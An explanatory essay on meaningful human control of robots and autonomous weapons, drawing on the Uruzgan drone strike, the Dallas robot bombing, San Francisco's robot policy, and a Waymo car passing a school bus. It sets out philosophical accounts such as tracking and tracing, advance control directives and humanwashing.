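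McChrystal also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew, and its inquiry was less critical of them. It found that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting the convoy's position and leaving the captain to decide whether it was flanking him. That isn't a good defence, because the captain had to decide without the analyst's opinion, which the crew had, that the convoy was too far away to be flanking.

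The crew does not deserve all the blame. The captain heard about possible children, and his air controller wanted a strike before the drone had found the convoy. The analysts missed the women, and the staff at Kandahar had doubts that they didn't pass on. If any one of these errors had been avoided, the people in the vehicles might have lived, but it is hard to find one that would have caused the attack by itself.

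The investigation led to changes in training and vocabulary. McHale recommended banning "military-aged male", the crew's usual term for the men on the screen, because it implied that all of them were fighters. The Army later warned in its guidance that words such as "flanking" can suggest a hostile intent that isn't there. These corrections are useful, but a crew that is looking for fighters can still mistake civilians for them while using neutral terms.

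McHale concluded that the attack was within the rules of engagement, although it violated the intent of a separate directive meant to protect civilians. Holder, who studied the transcripts, argues that the rules shaped what people looked for. To justify a strike, they had to identify weapons, adult males and hostile movement, so they spent the morning trying to do so and hardly considered that the passengers might not be insurgents. He doesn't claim that anyone knowingly attacked civilians.

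The transcripts largely support Holder. The air controller repeatedly told the aircraft what he still needed to strike, and the drone crew looked for it. But the same requirements also delayed the attack, because the captain waited more than three hours for them to be met. If the staff at Kandahar had used that time to send their own assessment, the delay might have saved the convoy. Holder acknowledges that a single case can't establish how common this behaviour is.

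### Whether anyone could refuse

Several people could have stopped the attack or slowed it down. When the ground team first asked the gunship to fire ahead of the vehicles, to block their path, its commander was reluctant. His sensors couldn't distinguish men from women and children, so he asked for the drone to take a look. The ground team agreed to wait. (Once the drone had looked, he pressed for a strike himself.)

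The air controller told McHale that he would have refused an order to attack a senior Taliban leader without approval from higher up. He accepted this order because he believed the convoy was an imminent threat, which the captain could deal with on his own authority.

The helicopter crews had the last chance to object, but they had little reason to. They had worked with this Special Forces team before, and one pilot believed the team was about to be overrun. What they had heard about the convoy came from the people asking for the attack. The right to refuse an order protects civilians only if the person who has it can find out that the order is mistaken.

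The drone crew knew the most, but the captain hadn't asked them to fire, so they had no order they could refuse. They could still have prevented the attack by repeating what the analyst had written.

### Control spread over an organisation

In the international debate on autonomous weapons, people often judge a machine against a human operator. On this view, a pilot who releases a bomb has meaningful control over it, whereas nobody may have such control over a weapon that picks its own target. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, examines how armed forces work in practice and argues that control in military targeting is spread over planning, legal review and execution, so it cannot be understood by looking only at the last operator. In a 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, she had already questioned whether the pilot's direct control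 of the weapon is what matters.

In an invented example, planners study a warehouse for two weeks and choose an hour when it should be empty. Specialists select a weapon that should spare the houses next door, a lawyer reviews the plan, and a general approves it. A pilot flying above the clouds then releases the weapon at the coordinates she was given, without ever seeing the warehouse. If a family has moved in, she probably won't know. Whether she had enough control over the weapon would not explain their deaths, so an investigator would learn more by asking who last checked the building.

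Others also accept that a person can control a weapon without seeing its target. Just Security, for example, counts it as meaningful human control when a fighter pilot relies entirely on sensors to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

The Uruzgan strike supports Ekelhof's criticism. Someone who studied only the helicopter crews would find trained people responding to an authorised request, and would miss almost everything that went wrong. But the strike is also a difficult case for the idea that an organisation can exercise control as a whole, because when many people share control, it is possible that none of them has all the relevant information. Analysts doubted that the convoy was attacking, a lawyer advised against a strike, and a commander's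 staff had settled on stopping the vehicles. The attack went ahead because none of this reached the captain.

Ekelhof could reply that a planned attack works differently. In the warehouse example, the lawyer finishes her review before the pilot takes off, whereas at Khod the legal review and the attack happened simultaneously in different places. This reply is fair, and it suggests that spreading control is safer when each stage has to finish before the next can start. In Baum and Laux's terms, the legal review should have been a gate. A compulsory gate would be dangerous for soldiers already under fire, who may not have time to wait for a lawyer, but the captain's team was not under fire from the convoy and had been watching for almost four hours.

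The opposite solution is to give one person all the information. A video receiver might have helped the captain less than expected, because portable receivers had unreliable reception and screens that were hard to read in sunlight. The typed messages would probably have been more useful. If he had read for himself that the convoy was too far away to be flanking, he might at least have asked why the analyst thought so. But he was also directing a search and questioning dozens of detainees, and could easily have missed the message.

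A more modest remedy is to make one person at each stage responsible for passing on any evidence against the attack, in its original words. This wouldn't require anyone to know everything. It would also let an investigator find out who had withheld a doubt, instead of blaming whoever was last in line.

Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is not the only or the best way to describe what people do in targeting. Her point about where to look is more convincing than this conclusion, since one could keep the concept and apply it to the whole organisation. Most people would hesitate to say there was meaningful control at Khod, where a person approved every step but the one with the authority to attack lacked information that others without that authority had.

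### Dallas

On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, shot police officers at the end of a protest march in Dallas. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). Police cornered him inside a community college and negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. They then killed him with an explosive charge carried by a remotely operated robot, the first time an American police department had used a robot to kill someone.

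The police chief, David Brown, said he had made the decision because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat to his officers and the public, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that the department's command staff agreed to use the robot. Both accounts can be true, since a chief can consult his staff and still make the decision himself. They establish who approved the killing, but not who first proposed it or who operated the robot.

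Brown's decision differed from the captain's at Khod because the police had no doubt that the man in the building was dangerous. The dispute was over whether they had to kill him then. Police officers usually justify deadly force by an immediate danger to themselves or someone else. A robot weakens part of that justification, because its operator is out of the line of fire and the department can accept losing the machine. But the robot didn't remove the danger to the officers guarding the corridors, or to those who would have had to go in and arrest him.

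Brown's strongest reason was that talking had failed. The best evidence for or against this would be the transcripts of the negotiations, but KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reported that they had been withheld, along with ballistic reports and other evidence. Someone who read them might conclude that Johnson was about to attack again, or that the police could have waited until morning.

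In January 2018, a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, declined to charge the officers. Sending the case to a grand jury didn't imply suspicion; the local prosecutor, quoted in WPTV's *Officials*, explained that a grand jury has to examine every police shooting. The outcome also didn't amount to approval of the method, because a decision can be unwise without being a crime.

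The chain of command in Dallas was much shorter than at Khod, which made it clearer who was responsible. Brown publicly accepted the decision as his own, so the officer who drove the robot was unlikely to become a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure.

It is less clear whether the operator could have refused. An officer can take his hands off the controls, and the hours of negotiation would have given him more time to object than a rescue pilot gets. But he might have faced discipline, and a colleague could have taken his place. It would also have been hard to tell a chief who had just lost officers to wait longer.

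It is also unclear whether Brown knew what the operator saw. When the case closed, CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported that little more was known about the decision to use the robot. If Brown relied on other people's reports, he needed to know shortly before the detonation whether Johnson was still armed, whether he was trying to surrender and whether anyone else was nearby. The operator may have been best placed to notice a change, and so needed clear authority to stop.

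### San Francisco's rule

Six years later, San Francisco tried to decide in advance who could approve such a killing. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for its use. Fortune (2022) reported that only the San Francisco and Oakland departments had publicly discussed robots as part of this process. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 for a policy allowing police to use robots for deadly force. In the police department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott called this "a last resort option".

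Under the wording printed in SF Independent Journal, someone's life had to be in imminent danger, and officers had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation without success, or concluded that they wouldn't work. The last option weakened the rule by letting officers skip the other methods if they expected them to fail. Brown could probably have met this standard in Dallas after several hours of negotiation.

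Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could approve using a robot as a deadly weapon, according to Government Fleet. Scott also told CNN that only specially trained officers would operate the robots.

Reserving the decision for three people prevents an officer at the scene, who may be frightened or angry, from making it alone, and lets the public know who is responsible. But a senior officer doesn't necessarily know more. At Khod, Colonel Benton outranked everyone else in the dispute and was wrong about which way the vehicles were going. A captain who had just arrived in the room thought to ask how far away they were.

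A better rule would also specify what the approving officer must see or hear before giving approval, and how recent that information must be. It would let the robot's operator stop if the situation changed, without first finding one of three senior officers. Starting the operation would still require a senior officer's approval, but anyone who saw a man put down his gun could halt it.

The policy lasted a week. After protests, the supervisors voted on 6 December to bar police from using robots to kill. The Associated Press called the vote unanimous in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022), but Wynkoop gives it as 8 to 3 in *Killer Police Robots Won’t Be Coming to SF After All*. KQED reported that the ban was interim and needed a second vote, and that the supervisors had sent the policy back for more work. Supervisor Connie Chan said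 this would give experts time to offer their views.

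## What makes human control of a robot meaningful

A person can be present while a robot does harm, and even press the button that starts it, without having much say in what happens. Philosophers and lawyers say such a person lacks "meaningful human control". The term refers to the requirement that people, and not only machines, control what a system does in a way that allows them to be held responsible for it.

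### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Article 36 (2015) added that this had to mean more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

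Other people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, pointed out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A person can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a general may have a missile system that never does anything she has forbidden, and still know nothing about a particular launch.

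The United States prefers the word "judgment" to "control". Its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that American officials consider "control" misleading and too restrictive because it suggests that a weapon needs constant human input. At the UN, an American delegation argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they approved its recommended strikes by reflex.

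Article 36 and the American delegation agree that pressing a button isn't enough, but Article 36 concludes that control must be meaningful, while the delegation thinks control is the wrong thing to ask for. Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" is exact, but "appropriate" is more convenient for a government because it can decide for itself how much judgement a weapon needs. The directive does include some direct control, since a weapon that can't complete an attack as its operator intended must break it off or ask for further human input.

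The UN's group of government experts now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). The experts have agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave them two more years to develop the rules and recommend a legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

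The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty sets out how much control a person must have over one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations a month before the conference. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists accuse Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

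The phrase "meaningful human control" is now also applied to machines other than weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the phrase's purpose as specifying the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps, in which nobody is responsible for what a system did. Driverless cars can create these gaps as easily as weapons can.

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers need to know what "meaningful" control requires before they can design for it. The most influential account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for what they do if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may not meet the first condition,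 because they can see a good reason to help a person in the street and still be unable to go out. A brainwashed person does act on reasons, but those reasons are someone else's, so the second condition isn't met.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the robot as part of the means people use to decide and act. They set two conditions that a system must meet.

- **Tracking:** The system must respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery separates the person from the effect.
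- **Tracing:** At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold its effects against them.

Tracking depends on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a good record isn't enough to establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. The software was detecting snow, which happened to appear in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

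Human control of a robot is meaningful only if the robot responds to both facts and human reasons. Otherwise, a weapon might recognise children perfectly and attack them anyway, or be programmed to spare them but fail to detect them.

Under tracing, a person can be responsible for a harm because of a decision made long before it. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he could have decided not to drink. With a robot, someone other than the operator, such as a designer or a commander, may have made the earlier decision.

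Tracing requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly how limited it is, but think its use is the commander's business. The commander accepts responsibility, but overestimates the weapon because he has never trained with it. No one person both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use, so the condition fails, even though nobody was careless about their own part.

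A system can be under meaningful human control and still be bad. On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and unlawfully uses it for that reason, has meaningful control over it. This sounds odd, but it is useful because it prevents her from blaming the weapon.

### Immediate intentions and distant reasons

Tracking does not specify whose reasons should count. A later version of the theory arranges reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does. The most proximal are immediate intentions, such as braking or steering left. Plans, such as getting home, are more distal, and the laws and values that limit everybody's plans are more distal still. Distal reasons are usually older and more complex, and they work through proximal ones. For example, a driver carries out the plan of getting home by making a series of turns.

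The scale resembles Michon's three levels of driving, but it extends beyond the driver to companies, legislators and society. The real-time operator typically supplies the proximal reasons, and the strategic decision-maker supplies the distal ones. Either can lose control of the robot while the other keeps it. If the operator mishears which room to search, a robot that obeys every movement of her joystick tracks her intentions but not the plan.

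A fatal crash in 2016 shows why proximal reasons aren't enough. A Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise, drove into a lorry. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry, nor had the car slowed down when he failed to respond to its earlier warnings. More automation could have given him more control in this sense, by making the car respond to his intention to arrive safely as reliably as it responded to the pedal.

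Under one simple design rule, a robot follows the most proximal reason, the one closest to the immediate action, unless it conflicts with a more distal one, such as a broader goal or a law. In an invented example, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog towards a wreck she can't see. Her car overrides her steering and swerves round the wreck, because she also wants to get home safely. John, in another car, sees the same wreck and tries to drive on. His car takes over the controls and pulls over, because the law requires him to help.

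Lucy would be glad of what her car did, but John's case is more troubling. The scale shows only which reasons compete, so someone still has to decide which laws a car should enforce against the person inside it.

The scale also ranks reasons, not people. When the rescue pilot refused to turn his robot under the slab, he overruled the mission specialist for a reason more distal than her instruction, since a trapped robot would have ended the search. An operator may be the first to see that an order no longer serves its purpose, and a design that always gave the strategic decision-maker priority would prevent the operator from acting on that knowledge.

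### Whose reasons the car in Austin followed

The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus.

Texas law required the car to wait so that children could get on safely. Waymo also wanted it to wait, and had already recalled its software for failing to do so. The agent presumably wanted this too, and the car had no passenger in a hurry. Their reasons didn't conflict, yet the car did what none of them wanted. It acted on the agent's answer rather than on the reasons that the agent or anyone else had.

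Asking what would have happened otherwise gives the same result. If the bus had been parked with its lights off, "No" would have been correct and the car should have gone. But the lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, so the car should have stayed. Instead it went, as it would have with the lights off. The car and agent together therefore failed to track the one fact that mattered, which was whether the bus was signalling traffic to stop.

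A single failure doesn't settle whether a system tracks well enough, because the theory requires only sufficient responsiveness and sets no numerical threshold. But Waymo's cars had broken the school bus rules repeatedly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would expect a driverless car to always be able to obey the traffic rules. That seems the right standard for a rule that protects children beside a road.

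Ranking the law above the agent's answer might not have helped, because the car had queried the agent to find out whether the law applied. Unless its own sensors had already detected the stop arms, the car needed better evidence.

Tracing requires a person who understood enough to answer for the result. The agent is a poor candidate, though the most obvious one. Anyone trained in the rules knows that passing a stopped school bus endangers children, but the agent may not have known that a one-word answer could let the car proceed. Waymo describes such answers as one input among others, which the software can reject, and an agent who believed this might have expected the car to check. The NTSB hasn't reported what this agent believed.

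Waymo's engineers knew how the software used an answer, but they weren't watching the bus and may have relied on the agent to answer correctly. Much as with the programmers and the commander, the people who had the knowledge weren't the ones making the decision.

The managers who kept the cars running during school bus hours, after the school district had asked them to stop, are better candidates. They knew about the violations, could find out how the cars used an agent's answer, and could expect parents and regulators to hold them responsible. As far as an outsider can tell, they satisfy the tracing condition. But the condition requires a person rather than a company, and the NTSB's preliminary account of Waymo doesn't identify any of these managers.

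The car's departure was therefore not under meaningful human control, because tracking failed, but somebody can still fairly be held responsible for it. The tracing condition is too easy to meet, however, because almost any large company employs someone who was "in a position to understand", even if nobody there actually thought about school buses. A stricter version would require identifying who did understand and what they did about it.

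A Mars rover drive does better on both counts. When Perseverance slipped on a sandy ripple in 2022, it stopped at the limit its planners had set. Stopping put their more distal reason, to avoid getting stuck, ahead of their immediate instruction to drive on. On firmer ground the rover would have kept going. The planners knew the rover well and knew they would have to explain it if the rover got stranded. Tracking depends on whether the rover responds to the right reasons, and people can supply those reasons hours in advance, so the signal delay doesn't prevent it.

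### Prior orders or real-time intervention

Some military researchers prefer the term "meaningful human command" to "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes three situations in which nobody can supervise a machine well in real time. There may be too many machines, as in a swarm. The machine may act too fast, as in missile defence. Or it may act so slowly that the person watching it stops paying attention, as when an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean.

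Devitt's proposed solution is an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which tells doctors what a patient wants if she becomes unable to decide. Before writing one, the people responsible would work with the machine in exercises, trials and simulations. A simulation would slow a fast system down, or speed a slow one up, until people could follow each decision. Then, under their own authority and without time pressure, they would record what the machine may do.

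Hepworth and colleagues draw on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They argue that thinking in terms of "control" means assuming that machines have little autonomy, and leads to micromanagement. In the Australian doctrine they cite, command includes responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is the narrower task of getting orders carried out.

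Their criticism does not apply to tracking and tracing, which never required anyone to operate the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and well in advance. The criticism applies better to scholars such as Peter Asaro, who insists that a human operator must make a decision close in time to each attack.

The case for deciding late is that better information is available by then. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) argues that control at the moment of decision can use everything known about the situation, provided that someone passes it on, while control beforehand allows more time for moral thought but relies on less accurate information. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective human supervision of autonomous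 weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation.

Defenders of prior command can reply that late information is useless to someone who has no time to think about it. Devitt notes that practice can speed up quick, habitual judgements, but not careful reasoning. A person with half a second to veto a missile defence system will either let it fire or stop it at random. Even several hours of live human attention can end badly if people focus on the wrong things, as in the Uruzgan strike.

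The other side can reply, with good reason, that orders given in advance are only as good as the forecast behind them. Drawing on the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list what a general would have to judge before releasing an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the likely presence of civilians, the chance that an enemy has tampered with the software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time. They doubt that a commander can assess all this merely because the procedure requires it.

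The comparisons with medicine and with human subordinates are also weaker than they seem. Unlike a patient's directive, which puts her own body at risk, an advance control directive puts other people at risk. A doctor can ask the family what the patient meant, and a lieutenant can radio back or refuse if orders stop making sense. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that several principles of mission command fit machines only in some contexts, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for her proposal.

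The vaguer the order, the more the machine has to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out the decision of the people who launched it at a ship. A mine that explodes when it hears a certain kind of engine must interpret more, and an uncrewed vessel ordered to attack anything it classifies as a threat must interpret even more. They admit that nobody can draw a clear line between these cases. Prior command is convincing as human control of the torpedo, but the armed vessel's commander has let the vessel decide what counts as a threat.

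Van Diggelen and colleagues sensibly recommend deciding as much as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. Rover planners would work in roughly this way if Mars were close enough for real-time control. The recommendation also fits Baum and Laux's condition that a standing limit counts as control only while someone can revise it. How much real-time control a robot needs depends largely on what happens if it stops and waits. A rover on a ripple can wait a week for new orders, but an interceptor that waits will let the missile through.

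### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human nearest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the operator takes the blame, and little of it falls on the system and its makers.

Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that unexpectedly hands control to its driver in a difficult situation on a motorway. The driver has too little time to understand the traffic, let alone respond to it, and the car crashes. He was nominally in control, but the car's design made it impossible for him to use that control.

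The agent in Austin could be in the same position if the lights on the bus were hard to see on the screen. If they were plainly visible, the agent deserves some of the blame.

Tesla's remote operators have more control of the car than Waymo's agents do. If a Tesla operator drives into a fence, the involvement of a computer doesn't by itself make it unfair to blame the operator.

Operators are also partly responsible for the role they accept. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who work with such a system must check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A remote driver who takes over cars despite knowing that her video freezes every afternoon can't put all the blame on the network. Designers must make this check possible. The operator's duty to check seems fair for an airline pilot, who can refuse to fly, but less so for a new employee who would lose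 her job for asking.

### Humanwashing

Companies can also reassure people before anything goes wrong by pointing to a human who has little control. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They object to the phrase "human in the loop", which suggests that somebody is making a system safe without saying what that person sees or can change.

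The law can encourage token human involvement. Wilson and colleagues note that some of the rights in the EU's data protection rules apply only where a decision rests "solely" on automated processing. A company can therefore avoid them by adding a person, whether or not that person affects the decision.

A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone where the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. Similarly, in the drilling experiment with a construction robot, a person's help lowered the robot's success in normal conditions and raised it when much of the target area was hidden. Because adding a human can make a robot worse at its job, a company that claims human control makes its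 robot safer should have to demonstrate it.

Wilson and colleagues aim their criticism at decision software, such as systems that recommend medical treatment. They accept that a remotely operated robot has a real loop, in which information comes back from the sensors and instructions go out to the motors.

Some robots fall between the two. A Waymo agent receives a question, sends an answer and may be looking at another car before the first one has moved. That is closer to decision software than to a joystick. But it would be hard to accuse Waymo of humanwashing, because it plays down what its agents contribute and insists that the software does the driving. Exaggerating a person's role makes a system look safer than it is, while minimising it makes the software look more capable. In either case, the public needs to know how often the person's answer changes what the robot does. Waymo withheld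 that figure from Senator Markey.

### Conditions in practice

For all their differences, these accounts largely agree on what a person needs in order to have real control.

- **Information:** The person must know the facts on which the decision depends, and what the robot will do with an order or an answer.
- **Time:** They must have long enough to understand the situation and think, either at the moment of action or beforehand.
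- **Authority:** Their decision must have an effect, and they must be allowed to say no.
- **Competence:** They need training with the particular machine, including its failures, and must know what is expected of them.
- **A working stop:** Someone or something must be able to halt the robot in time, and the halted robot must be reasonably safe.

There is least agreement on how a robot should be stopped. The Red Cross wants people to be able to deactivate a weapon, whereas American policy also accepts a weapon that ends its own attack. If a signal can't reach a robot in time, only an automatic stop is possible. This still counts as human control if people chose the limit and understood what would trigger the stop.

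The main dispute is whether a person must decide on each use of force or may approve a class of actions in advance. Asaro holds that a person must decide each time. Devitt and Hepworth and colleagues accept advance approval, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept it if commanders really understand their weapons. For lethal force, those who favor advance approval should have to justify it, because a mistaken forecast can't be corrected after someone is dead.

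The accounts also differ on how many people meaningful control requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one individual who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it, while Ekelhof looks for control in the organisation as a whole. An organisation may need many people to meet the five conditions, but at least one person has to know whether the others have met them.

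Some people would reject certain robots even if all the conditions held. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The Holy See has argued that it is wrong in principle to leave a human life to a machine, however advanced.
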